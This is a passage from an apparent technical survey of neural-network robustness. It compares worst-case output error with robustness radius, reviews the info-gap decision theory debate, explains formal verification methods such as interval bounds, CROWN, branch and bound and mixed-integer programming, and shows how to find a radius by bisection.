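These answers constrain the radii much more loosely. Barring an exact tie, input 4 has a radius below 0.018 for τ = 0.01 and above 0.018 for τ = 0.02. Narrowing down either radius would require repeating the checks with other values of δ.

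Input 1 took by far the longest. The solver took five seconds to find a change of 0.01, about two hours to find one of 0.02, and more than ten hours to prove that 0.03 was impossible. The worst-case error for this input lies between 0.02 and 0.03, which suggests that queries near the worst-case error are the hardest, although five inputs are too few to establish this. Using five machines cut the time for the ten-hour proof by a factor of about four and the time for the two-hour search by a factor of almost ten, presumably because a search can stop as soon as any machine finds a violation, whereas a proof has to cover every case.

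*Analytical Verification of Deep Neural Network Performance for Time-Synchronized Distribution System State Estimation* (Azimian, Moshtagh and colleagues, 2023) computes both the robustness radius and the worst-case error for the same networks, which estimate the voltage at every node of a local power grid from a few precise sensors. One grid was a modified version of a standard 34-node test system with sensors at three nodes. The rated sensor error was 0.05% for magnitudes and 0.025 degrees for angles. To find the worst-case error, the paper maximises and minimises each estimate over all sensor errors within these limits and keeps the larger deviation.

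At every node with reported voltage magnitudes, the worst-case error was larger than the largest error on the test data, so testing alone understated how wrong the network could be. The worst-case error shrank as the data set grew from 7,500 to 12,500 samples, though each increase helped less than the one before.

They then fixed the error in the estimate at 1% and looked for the smallest sensor error that could cause it. At 10 of the 30 nodes they list, no sensor error could cause a 1% error. Among the other nodes, the smallest sensor error that could was 0.82% at the most sensitive node, about 16 times the rated sensor error, and 10.6% at the least sensitive.

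The other grid was a real one in a large American city, with sensors at only one point. The output limit there was lower, at 0.2%. At 527 of the 642 nodes, no sensor error could push the output past the limit, and at the remaining 115 it took a sensor error of at least 5.4%, over 100 times the rated value.

The worst-case errors are more useful to an operator whose sensors are already in place, because they show how accurate the estimates will be. Someone choosing sensors would get more use from the smallest harmful sensor errors. On the test grid, for example, sensors ten times less accurate would still keep these voltage estimates within 1%, at least under the operating conditions studied. Azimian and colleagues measured errors from the true voltage rather than from the network's undisturbed estimate, so their two quantities are not exactly ω and r. If an estimate is already off by 0.4%,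 a further change of 0.6% reaches the 1% limit.

### Bounds under random noise

To get their high-probability bound, Levene and Harris add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the inputs of a whole data set and compute the mean squared error against the correct answers. They simulate the noise many times to estimate the level that this error stays at or below 95% of the time. The worst-case error ω instead covers every perturbation of a single input and measures the change from the model's own output.

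Worst-case noise can change a model's output far more than random noise of similar size. Suppose a model adds up the 784 pixel values of a small image. If every pixel changes by σ in the same direction, the sum changes by 784σ. Independent random errors with standard deviation σ mostly cancel, so 95% of the time the sum changes by less than about 55σ. This 95% bound suits ordinary sensor noise, but it does not protect against an attacker or against errors that all have the same sign, such as those from a badly calibrated instrument.

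Levene and Harris divided their bound by the error without noise and plotted the result against σ for five networks, each trained on a different data set. To compare the curves, they rescaled them to the same height and measured the share of the noise range over which each lay below the others. By this index, a network that predicts cancer death rates was the most robust and one that recognises handwritten digits was the least.

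The order changes if the output limit is fixed instead. Suppose the limit is twice the error without noise, a threshold that Levene and Harris also report. With noise on every numeric input, the cancer network reaches this limit at σ = 0.05, the earliest of the five. The digit network reaches it at 0.15, and a network for diagnosing heart disease has not reached it even at σ = 1. The index doesn't show this difference because rescaling removes the height of each curve, and the fitted curve for the cancer network levels off at about 240 times its error without noise.

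### Bounding both measures with a Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz constant L, which gave a lower bound on the label radius in the previous section, also bounds both measures here:

ω(δ) ≤ Lδ and r(τ) ≥ τ/L

The bound on the radius follows from the bound on the error, because at a distance of τ/L the output can change by at most L · τ/L = τ. The same L therefore gives a bound on the error at every distance and on the radius for every tolerance.

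For Model B, L is 1.5 and both bounds are exact. For Model A, L is 4, its steepest slope, so the bounds are ω(1) ≤ 4 and r(2) ≥ 0.5, while the true values are 1 and 1.25. These bounds are loose because they apply the steepest slope everywhere, and Model A is that steep only beyond x = 1. Comparing the two values of L would also suggest that Model B is more robust at every distance, and so would miss the crossing.

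A local constant, which has to hold only inside a given ball, can give a tighter bound. Model A has a slope of 1 within a distance of 1, so ω(1) ≤ 1, and this bound is exact. But the constant is valid only up to that distance, so for the radius it gives only r(2) ≥ 1. Extending the ball past 1 includes the slope of 4, which makes the bound worse again.

For a large network, even the smallest valid L is hard to find. It is easier to bound each layer separately and multiply the bounds, but this adds more slack. In the clipped function, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), each unit changes by at most as much as x, and the output subtracts one unit from the other, so the layer-by-layer bound is 2. The true constant is 1, because the two units cancel whenever both are active. For τ = 0.5, the layer-by-layer bound gives a guaranteed radius of 0.25, half the true value. Levene and Harris rely on measurements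 instead of the Lipschitz approach, which they say limits computational efficiency and the functions such networks can represent.

### The case for each measure

The argument for reporting worst-case error has two premises:

1. The input noise has a known limit.
2. The harm done by an output error grows with its size.

If the input perturbation has a known limit and larger output errors are worse, an engineer needs to know the largest output error within that limit. The power-grid study fits this case well because its sensors have a rated accuracy, and a 2% error in the voltage estimate is worse than a 1% error.

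The usual objection to worst-case error is that the noise limit is often a guess, since sensors age and may be installed badly. *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (Ben-Haim, 2012) argues more generally that a worst-case analysis needs a meaningful worst case. If processes are poorly understood or changing, nobody can draw the line between extreme events and impossible ones. Widening the limit to include everything the laws of science allow can make the analysis too conservative to be useful. The paper's examples are long-range climate models and species new to an ecosystem. A defender of worst-case error can answer that an uncertain limit calls for computing the error at several values of δ, but that amounts to plotting the error against δ, and the same curve also gives the radius.

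The argument for reporting the radius starts from different premises:

1. The application sets a tolerance, and any output within it is good enough.
2. Nobody can put a reliable limit on the noise.
3. A model that stays within the tolerance under more noise is the safer choice.

The radius depends on a fixed tolerance, but few applications have a sharp line between good enough and unacceptable. For τ = 1.5, Model A has a larger radius than Model B, 1.125 against 1, but at a distance of 2, Model A's output is off by 5 and Model B's by 3. If large errors do much more harm than small ones, Model B may be the better choice. Ben-Haim responds to this kind of objection by appealing to satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for meeting a requirement instead of seeking the best possible result. Some requirements are explicit, such as a regulator's maximum failure rate, while others become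 clear on reflection. For example, stockbrokers may promise to maximise a client's wealth, but they only need to do better than other brokers.

An analyst can compute the radius without knowing how large the noise will be, but needs some idea of its size to decide whether a radius of, say, 0.8% is enough. Ben-Haim accepts this and leaves it to the analyst's judgement. The noise estimate is unnecessary only when the aim is to choose between models rather than to approve one.

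The premise that tolerating more noise makes a model safer is the hardest to defend, because a larger radius does not always mean a higher probability of a safe output. If two models have radii of 1 and 1.2 around the same input in the same norm, the larger ball contains the smaller one, so noise is at least as likely to stay inside it. But inputs outside each ball may be safe too, and the model with the smaller radius may have more of them. Ben-Haim points to "proxy theorems", which state that, under particular conditions, any change to a decision that increases its robustness also makes success at least as likely. His simplest case is a choice between a familiar option with a known outcome and a new, uncertain one. Keeping the familiar option if it meets the requirement, and dropping it if it doesn't, can never lower the chance of success. The choice between two neural networks is rarely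 that simple, and their owners would have to check that the conditions of a proxy theorem hold.

### The objection that a radius is local

The longest dispute over a measure of this form concerns info-gap decision theory, Ben-Haim's method for making decisions when nobody knows how wrong the estimates are. The method surrounds a best estimate with larger and larger sets of possible values and finds how large a set can become before some value in it breaks a requirement. One version in his lecture notes defines robustness as the greatest uncertainty at which an algorithm's answer stays within a fixed amount of its original answer. This is the same as r(τ) when the algorithm is a model and the sets are balls around an input.

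Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, disputed both the novelty of the method and its use. Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, proves that the info-gap model is a special case of the maximin rule that Abraham Wald proposed in 1945, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. Applied to the radius, the proof describes a game in which a player chooses a distance δ and an opponent then chooses any input within that distance. The player wins δ if the output is within the tolerance and nothing otherwise, so the most the player can guarantee is the radius. For Model A with τ = 2, choosing 1.25 guarantees a win of 1.25, but choosing 1.3 wins nothing, because the opponent can pick x = 1.3, where the output is 2.2.

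Ben-Haim replied that the two rules can lead to different choices, and showed this with a pair of crossing curves like those of Models A and B. If two people both believe the noise can reach 1.5, the one who wants the best worst case chooses Model B, while the one who needs the output to stay within 1.5 chooses Model A. Both men are right about the mathematics, because Ben-Haim's example applies the maximin rule to the outcome itself, whereas Sniedovich applies it to a payoff he built from the size of the safe region. Ben-Haim grants that one can always describe an info-gap choice as a maximin choice by assuming a suitable noise limit, but he argues that decision makers cannot adjust their beliefs about the noise to make the two choices match.

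Sniedovich's more serious objection is that the result depends only on the neighbourhood of the estimate. He proves that info-gap robustness does not depend on the full range of possible values, as long as that range extends at least slightly beyond the safe region. The same is true of r(τ). For Model A with τ = 2, any change to the output at inputs more than 1.3 from x0 would leave the radius at 1.25. Sniedovich argues that if the estimate is poor, the true value may be far outside the region under study, and a worst case near the estimate is no guide to it.

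He illustrates this with an investor who splits a sum between two securities and needs a return of at least 10 per unit invested. With estimated values of 16 and 14, the info-gap method puts 60% into the first security, for a robustness of 7.2. With estimates of 20 and 20, it splits the money equally, for a robustness of 14.1. If the estimates are little better than guesses, he sees no reason to trust one answer over the other.

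The option with the larger radius can even fail more often. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2009), from a website critical of the theory, describes a pair of decisions like this, and the same can happen with models. Suppose Model C exceeds the tolerance only at distances between 1 and 1.1 from the original input, and Model D exceeds it at every distance above 1.2. Model D has the larger radius, 1.2 compared with 1. But if the models have a single input that can move by up to 10 in either direction, Model D fails on 88% of the range and Model C on 1%.

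Ben-Haim gave two answers to the charge that his theory is local. In 2010 he pointed out that the sets around the estimate usually grow without limit, so the analysis does not assume that the truth is nearby. In his 2012 article he argued that the greater the robustness, the farther from the estimate confidence is justified. In his view, when the maximum error is unknown, the right question is how wrong a model can be before the outcome becomes unacceptable.

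This explains how to interpret a radius, but it does not refute Sniedovich's theorem. The sets may grow without limit, but the calculation stops at the first violation, so nothing beyond that point affects the result. *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013) quotes a 2013 review in which the ecologists Hayes and colleagues concluded that future applications should not simply claim that the method handles severe and unbounded uncertainty.

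The objection is weaker when the estimate is good. Sniedovich himself accepts that solid data can justify the choice of estimate, though he adds that such cases do not involve severe uncertainty. A reading from a working sensor is usually close to the true value, so the region around that reading is what matters. The objection is much stronger when someone uses the radius at one input as evidence about inputs of a different kind.

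Worst-case error is just as local as the radius, since inputs farther away than δ have no effect on ω(δ). It also would not distinguish Models C and D by how often they fail, because a single bad input in the ball is enough to determine it. But the analyst chooses δ and can make it large enough to cover all the noise that might occur, whereas the radius is limited by the nearest violation. For a fragile model, the radius therefore covers only a small region, however much noise occurs in use.

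## Checking one candidate radius

A search for the robustness radius r(τ) tests a series of candidate distances. Testing a distance δ means checking whether any input within δ of the given input x0 changes the output by more than the tolerance τ. For a continuous model, r(τ) is less than δ if such an input exists and at least δ otherwise.

### Writing the question as linear conditions

Verifiers look for counterexamples, so the user has to describe what a counterexample would be. For a model with one output, it is an input x in the ball that meets at least one of these conditions:

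- Too high: f(x) > f(x0) + τ
- Too low: f(x) < f(x0) − τ

Running the network once on x0 gives f(x0), so the right-hand sides are fixed numbers and both conditions are linear in the output. If no input in the ball satisfies either condition, δ is safe.

A model with k outputs has 2k such conditions, joined by "or", so the aircraft-stress network from Airbus, which has 81 outputs, has 162. One can check them one at a time or all together. Ducoffe and colleagues check them together by giving each condition a variable that is either 0 or 1. Setting the variable to 1 enforces its condition, and at least one of the 162 variables has to be 1. Any solution is a counterexample for at least one output, and if there is no solution, all 81 outputs stay within their limits.

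For the label radius, the conditions compare scores instead. With k classes there are k − 1 conditions, one for each class other than the original, and each holds when that class scores at least as high as the original.

A linear solver also needs a linear description of the ball. The L∞ ball is the easiest, because each input has its own range, from δ below its original value to δ above it. The L1 ball needs an extra variable tᵢ for the size of the change in each input. The conditions tᵢ ≥ xᵢ − x0ᵢ and tᵢ ≥ x0ᵢ − xᵢ make tᵢ at least as large as the change, and one more condition limits the sum of all the tᵢ to δ.

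A linear solver cannot handle the L2 ball because its constraint is a sum of squares. The solver can instead search the L∞ ball with the same δ, which contains the L2 ball, so any "safe" answer is still valid. But the corners of that box are a distance of √n·δ from x0, where n is the number of inputs, so a counterexample in the box may lie far outside the L2 ball.

### Gradient attacks

The check that takes the least compute is a gradient attack such as projected gradient descent. With an output tolerance, the attack has to try both raising and lowering each output. The Airbus network therefore needs up to 162 attacks per input, and Ducoffe and colleagues ran each one for 20 steps. Before using attacks and verifiers, Airbus sampled random inputs around each test point, which was slow because 216 loads can vary at once.

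Even when an attack fails, the largest output change it found is a lower bound on the worst-case error ω(δ). The proof methods below give upper bounds on ω(δ). If the upper bound is at most τ, the ball is safe.

### Interval bounds

Interval arithmetic starts with the range of each input and computes a range for every unit, layer by layer. In a weighted sum, multiplying a range by a positive weight keeps its lower and upper ends in order, and multiplying by a negative weight swaps them. A ReLU replaces any negative end with zero. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

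This is how the fast verifier in the V-shaped example got a bound that was too loose. Model C shows how much of the radius such bounds can miss:

h(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x)

The output is 0 up to x = −1, rises linearly to 1 at x = 0, and stays at 1 after that. Let x0 = 0 and τ = 0.5. Increasing the input from x0 doesn't change the output, while decreasing it lowers the output by the distance moved, until the output reaches 0. The true radius is therefore 0.5.

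For any δ up to 1, interval arithmetic gives these ranges:

- x is between −δ and δ.
- ReLU(x + 1) is between 1 − δ and 1 + δ.
- ReLU(x) is between 0 and δ.
- h(x) is between 1 − 2δ and 1 + δ.

The output is 1 at x0, so the bound on the change is 2δ. The bound stays within the tolerance only up to δ = 0.25, which is half the true radius. The output never gets as low as 1 − 2δ, because x would have to be −δ in one unit and δ in the other at the same time.

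### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation gives tighter bounds because it keeps track of how each unit depends on the input. Suppose the value z going into a ReLU can range from l to u. If l ≥ 0, the unit outputs z, and if u ≤ 0, it outputs 0. In either case the unit is stable and needs no approximation. If l < 0 < u, the unit is unstable, and the method encloses its graph between two lines. The upper line runs from 0 at z = l to u at z = u. The lower line goes through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1.

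The best-known version, CROWN, works backwards from the output. It replaces each unstable unit with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the unit's weight, until the output is bounded by a linear function of the inputs. The largest change in a linear function over a ball is easy to compute in any of the three norms, as it was for the linear classifier with weights 3 and 4. CROWN can therefore handle the L2 ball directly, unlike a linear solver.

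In Model C with δ up to 1, ReLU(x + 1) is stable and equals x + 1. ReLU(x) is unstable and lies on or below the line (x + δ)/2. This gives

h(x) ≥ (x + 1) − (x + δ)/2 = 1 + x/2 − δ/2

The right-hand side is smallest at x = −δ, where it equals 1 − δ. Since ReLU(x) is never negative, h(x) is at most 1 + δ. The output therefore changes by at most δ, and linear relaxation certifies the true radius of 0.5. It does better than interval arithmetic because half of the x from one unit cancels against the other unit before the method computes the worst case.

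Linear relaxation can fail too. Let δ = 2 and τ = 1.2. This ball is safe, because Model C's output never changes by more than 1. But both units are now unstable. ReLU(x) lies on or below (x + 2)/2, and ReLU(x + 1) lies on or above α(x + 1). With α = 1, the lower bound on h(x) is x/2, which falls to −1 at x = −2, so the output might change by 2. With α = 1/2, the lower bound is −1/2 everywhere, so the change is at most 1.5. No other slope gives a tighter limit, and 1.5 is greater than τ, so the answer is "unknown".

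Basic CROWN sets the slopes by a fixed rule. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts them by gradient ascent to make the bound as tight as possible, which in this example improves it from 2 to 1.5.

### Splitting into cases

Branch and bound deals with loose bounds by dividing the problem:

1. Compute a bound for the whole ball. If it proves the ball safe, stop.
2. Otherwise, test the input that looks worst according to the bound. If it really breaks the tolerance, return it as a counterexample.
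3. If it is a false alarm, split the problem into two cases and repeat the process for each.

The ball is safe if every case is safe. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes two ways to split into cases. One divides the set of inputs, and the other makes an unstable unit active in one case and inactive in the other. In Model C, splitting at x = 0 does both because ReLU(x) switches there.

After this split, even interval arithmetic finds the true radius. For x between −δ and 0, with δ up to 1, ReLU(x) is 0 and h(x) is between 1 − δ and 1. For x between 0 and δ, interval arithmetic puts h(x) between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. In both cases h(x) differs from h(0) by at most δ, so it stays within the tolerance of 0.5 for δ up to 0.5.

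The same split also resolves the harder query at δ = 2. For negative x, linear relaxation with the best slopes bounds h(x) between 0 and 1. For positive x, both units are active and h(x) = (x + 1) − x = 1. The output changes by at most 1, so the ball is safe for τ = 1.2.

| Bound on the change in Model C | δ = 0.5 | δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1 | 3 |
| Linear relaxation, fixed slopes | 0.5 | 2 |
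| Linear relaxation, best slopes | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Best slopes and one split | 0.5 | 1 |
| True worst-case error | 0.5 | 1 |

Once a case fixes every unit as active or inactive, the network is linear for that case and a linear solver can check it exactly. Branch and bound is therefore complete for ReLU networks, but n unstable units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases.

A verifier's speed depends partly on how it uses each split. Fixing a unit deep in the network as active rules out some inputs, but ordinary CROWN cannot use that restriction when it bounds the output. An extension, β-CROWN, adds a term to the bound for each fixed unit and optimises the term's multiplier, β, together with the slopes. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), this avoids solving a linear program for every case, so a graphics processor can bound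 thousands of cases at once.

The order in which the verifier checks cases also matters. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) works through a small network with two inputs. It tracks a margin, which is positive when the bound proves a case safe. The margin for the whole region is −2.1, and the suspected counterexample is a false alarm. Splitting once gives two more false alarms. Splitting both cases again gives margins of 0.4, 0.4, −0.3 and −1.4, and the case with −1.4 contains a real counterexample. The standard order needs seven bound calculations to find it. The paper's tool, Oliva, prioritizes cases with more negative margins and needs five. If the region is safe, the order saves nothing, because the verifier has to prove every case.

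*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared Oliva with α,β-CROWN on 500 problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. The networks classified digits and small photographs, and the output condition was that the label stayed the same. Oliva found more counterexamples (44 against 7), but α,β-CROWN proved more problems safe (364 against 284).

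Ren and colleagues also found that the margin usually rises with each split, so their tool fixes several units at once and skips the cases in between. It settled 385 problems, compared with 371 for α,β-CROWN. Depending on the network, it took 17% to 29% less time on average, though up to 17% more in the worst cases.

Network size made a much larger difference than the choice of tool. α,β-CROWN settled 93 of 100 problems for a digit network with two layers of 256 units, but only 53 of 100 for one with four such layers.

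### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program leaves the choice of cases to a general-purpose solver. For each unstable unit y = ReLU(z), with z between l and u, it adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four linear conditions:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u · a
- y ≤ z − l · (1 − a)

The constraints force y to equal z when a = 1 and 0 when a = 0. Together with the conditions for the ball and the tolerance, they describe the counterexamples exactly. For Model C at δ = 0.5, only ReLU(x) needs a binary variable. The same encoding can be used to minimise the distance to a counterexample instead of checking a fixed δ.

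The solver usually begins by letting a take any value between 0 and 1. The four conditions then allow every point in the triangle between the ReLU's graph and the upper line of the linear relaxation. Tighter bounds l and u shrink this triangle, so they also speed up the exact method. The α,β-CROWN team uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks, with bounds from α-CROWN.

*E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) instead improves the search for counterexamples by solving a nonlinear program inside branch and bound that represents each ReLU exactly. On digits and small photographs, this program came much closer to the true worst case than projected gradient descent did, and the full verifier was substantially faster than mixed-integer programming.

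The exact methods began with very small networks. In 2017, Katz and colleagues reported that earlier dedicated tools could handle only networks such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Their solver, Reluplex, handled networks with 300 units by postponing splits. While searching for a solution, Reluplex lets units temporarily break the ReLU rule. It splits only on units that it cannot repair, so many units never needed a split.

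### Airbus's three-stage pipeline

Running the methods that need the least computation first saves the exact solver for the hardest inputs. Ducoffe and colleagues tested this on the aircraft-stress network, which has two hidden layers of 165 ReLU units. They checked the bow-tie rule at 1,000 test points, with each load varying by up to 5%.

The first stage was an attack by projected gradient descent. The second used CROWN to try to prove safety for the points where the attack had failed, and the third used a mixed-integer solver on the points still undecided. The table gives the results for two versions of the network, one trained for 2 epochs (passes over the training data) and one for 500.

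| | 2 epochs | 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted by the attack | 442 | 448 |
| Proved by CROWN | 554 | 529 |
| Proved by the exact solver | 4 | 23 |
| Time for all three stages | 16.6 s | 320 s |
| Time without CROWN | 19.8 s | 580 s |
| Time without the attack | 267 s | 827 s |
| Time for the exact solver alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |

The pipeline was 16 times as fast as the exact solver alone for the 2-epoch network and about 3 times as fast for the 500-epoch network. In both cases the attack found every violation, so the exact solver was needed only for the last few proofs. For the 500-epoch network, those 23 proofs took 307 of the 320 seconds, or about 13 seconds each.

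Leaving out the attack added a lot of work because the exact solver then had to find over 400 counterexamples itself. Leaving out CROWN made little difference for the 2-epoch network because the exact solver starts with its own bound calculation, which was enough for all but four of the points.

CROWN took 3.3 seconds for all 1,000 points of the 2-epoch network, while the attack took 10.7. Running CROWN first would probably be faster still, since the attack could then skip the points CROWN had already proved safe. Ducoffe and colleagues mention this order as an option but do not report a time for it.

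Longer training made CROWN less effective without making the network more stable. Ducoffe and colleagues expect the checks to become slower as they train more stable versions, because counterexamples will be harder to find. Nearly all the violations were in predictions larger than 10. For smaller predictions, the tolerance of 1 is wide enough that the network almost never exceeds it.

The pipeline checks one fixed δ per point rather than searching for the radius. For the 2-epoch network, the radius is at least 5% at the 558 safe points and below 5% at the other 442, but a safe point's radius could be 5.1% or 50%.

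### What verifiers can handle now

The yearly verification competition gives the broadest picture of what verifiers can do. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of the 2,699 tasks in the main track, or 95%. This figure is high partly because α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 tasks that use tiny sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. It settled 92% of the other tasks.

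These are its results on six sets of tasks, some from the competition's second track. Every set except the collision-avoidance tasks requires an unchanged or correct label.

| Task set | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per task | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 125 of 200 |
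| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 175 of 200 |
| VGG-16 photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min or less on average | 18 of 18 |

The ACAS Xu tasks show how much verifiers have improved. The original checks in 2017 took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools each settled all 186 tasks within the limit of just under two minutes per task.

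The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a model is to verify. VGG-16 is about 2,000 times as large as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled all of its tasks, some of which change only a single pixel. The transformers' designers kept them to two or three layers so that they could be verified, and each pixel could change by only 1/255 of its range. Their tasks are still hard, partly because the models contain more complicated operations than ReLUs, and partly because the designers removed images that a simple attack could refute or that a basic version of CROWN could easily prove safe. α,β-CROWN would have settled a higher share of tasks on a random sample of images.

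The number of unstable units is a better guide. The program ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more unstable units. α,β-CROWN settled 171 of 220 tasks on a mix of original and rewritten networks, even though the rewritten networks had three times the usual time limit.

Regression tasks are closer to the tolerance-based radius, and verifiers did well on them. Six tools settled all 62 tasks for the Collins Aerospace networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts. α,β-CROWN also settled all 194 tasks that check error limits and monotonicity for networks used inside computer systems, such as database indexes. The largest of these networks has 37 million parameters, but none has more than 308 inputs. α,β-CROWN settled 63 of 69 tasks for networks that predict how to run a power grid.

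A high number of "safe" answers can be misleading. The tool NNV answered "safe" on 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 tasks, far more than α,β-CROWN. It has an option for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. When the organisers recounted, allowing for rounding by accepting counterexamples that missed the limit by up to a millionth, 19 of the 190 answers were wrong.

The 2026 competition had 3,618 tasks across both tracks, with time limits totaling 147.5 hours per tool. Ladner and colleagues included a deliberately simple entry called SuperSimple, which runs a gradient attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never splits. It came ninth out of thirteen. The runner-up, Vibecheck, combines most of the methods in this section, including a fast form of branch and bound. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

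Better bounds can sometimes replace splitting. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) introduces a tighter relaxation that, without splitting, outperformed two strong branch-and-bound verifiers on benchmarks in the paper. Those verifiers had 150 seconds per problem, so the result might differ with more time.

Some networks remain hard to verify even with generous time limits. For a new set of tasks in 2026, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to be provably robust, using 10,000 test images for each network and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 checks, or 5%. The highest timeout rate was 14%, for a wide network that classifies small photographs, with a δ of 2/255. A narrower network for the same task had less than half as many timeouts. At 1,000 seconds each, the unfinished checks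 alone add up to almost five weeks of computing, and each covers only one δ for one image.

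## Finding the radius by repeated checks

A verifier checks whether the model is safe at one distance at a time. Bisection uses these checks to find the radius by testing the midpoint of an interval that contains it, keeping the half that must still contain it, and repeating. This works because if a distance is safe, every smaller one is too, and if it is unsafe, every larger one is too.

The search needs a starting distance U with a known counterexample, and a precision η, the interval width at which it can stop.

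1. Set a = 0 and b = U.
2. If b − a is at most η, stop and report a and b.
3. Ask the verifier about the midpoint, m = (a + b)/2.
4. If the answer is "safe", set a to m. If it is "unsafe", set b to m. Go back to step 2.

At every stage, a is safe and the ball of radius b contains a counterexample. This holds at the start because distance 0 is always safe, and step 4 preserves it. For a continuous model, r(τ) is therefore at least a and less than b, however early the search stops. The lower end a is a certified radius. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines the task as finding a distance with a proof of safety and a distance with a counterexample that are no further apart than a chosen precision.

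Each call halves the interval, so its width after n calls is U/2ⁿ. Reducing the width to η or less therefore takes log₂(U/η) calls, rounded up. Making η ten times smaller adds only three or four calls.

In the Model A example, x0 = 0, τ = 2 and the true radius is 1.25. At x = 3 the model's output is 9, so U = 3 is a valid starting value.

| Call | Distance tested | Largest output change | Answer | Interval afterwards |
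|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 | unsafe | 0 to 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | safe | 0.75 to 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.125 | 1.5 | safe | 1.125 to 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.3125 | 2.25 | unsafe | 1.125 to 1.3125 |
| 5 | 1.21875 | 1.875 | safe | 1.21875 to 1.3125 |

Five calls leave an interval of width 0.094 containing 1.25. For a precision of 0.01, U/η is 300, which lies between 2⁸ = 256 and 2⁹ = 512, so the search takes nine calls. Testing 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on would take 126 calls.

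Bisection works with any verifier because it uses only the verifier's answers. Katz and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that a solver such as Reluplex could find the label radius by bisection.

### Other families of input sets

Bisection works for any input sets that grow with a single number, not only for balls. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) uses it for changes in image contrast. The network, an Airbus prototype, sorts small grey images taken from a taxiing aircraft into aircraft, vehicles, people and empty scenes. A contrast change increases or decreases every pixel's difference from a fixed grey level by up to a fraction γ. The output condition is that the label stays the same.

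One experiment considered nine values of γ for each of 1,145 images. Bisection needed 3,915 calls to the verifier, an average of 3.4 per image. The answers for the other 62% of the image and γ pairs followed without a call.

They also combined noise with a uniform shift in brightness, which gives a grid of five noise levels and six brightness levels. Reducing either disturbance never makes a safe combination unsafe, so the boundary between safe and unsafe combinations is a staircase across the grid. Their algorithm follows this boundary from a corner, which reduced the number of calls by 59%. Even so, the analysis of 48 images did not finish within the limits of 22,500 seconds per query and 80 hours per image.

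The same walk could find radii for several output tolerances at once. A distance that is safe for one tolerance is safe for every larger tolerance, so distances and tolerances also form a grid with a staircase boundary. The walk starts at the smallest distance and the smallest tolerance, then moves to the next distance after a "safe" answer and to the next tolerance after an "unsafe" one. With ten distances and ten tolerances, this takes at most 19 calls, whereas ten separate bisections could take 40. With a hundred distances and ten tolerances, the walk could take 109 calls, and separate bisections at most 70.

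### Starting closer to the radius

An attack can supply the upper end of the starting interval, and a fast but incomplete method can supply the lower end. For Model A, the Lipschitz bound τ/L gives a safe distance of 0.5. If an attack also finds the violation at x = 1.5, the search starts from an interval of width 1, and reaching a precision of 0.01 takes seven calls instead of nine.

The lower end can also come from a separate bisection. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) runs the same search with both the complete and incomplete modes of the ERAN verifier. The complete mode gives a value close to the exact radius. The incomplete mode gives an underestimate but can handle much larger networks. An analyst can run the incomplete search first and start the complete one from its result. Only the lower end carries over, because the upper end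 of the incomplete search is a distance that the verifier failed to prove safe, and it may well be safe.

Without a known counterexample, the search can start at a small distance and double it until a check fails. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026), for example, initially sets the upper end of the search range to 0.01, raises it exponentially until the verifier can no longer prove safety, and then bisects the range a fixed number of times.

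The first guess affects how many calls the search needs. Doubling from 0.01 on Model A takes eight calls to reach an unsafe distance, 1.28. The radius then lies between 0.64 and 1.28, and narrowing it to a precision of 0.01 takes another six calls, for a total of 14. Doubling from 1 reaches an unsafe distance on the second call and needs nine calls in total. *QVIP* (2022), a method for networks that compute with low-precision integers, instead extends the range by a fixed step, and according to the paper, both the starting radius and the step must be chosen carefully. With fixed steps, the number of calls before bisection begins grows in proportion to the radius. However, a search over whole-number distances ends with the exact radius, because there are no other distances to check between consecutive whole numbers.

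Doubling never ends if the radius is infinite, as it is for the clipped function with τ = 1. The analyst therefore has to set a maximum distance, such as the full range of the sensor. If that distance is safe, the radius is at least that large.

### Using the counterexample

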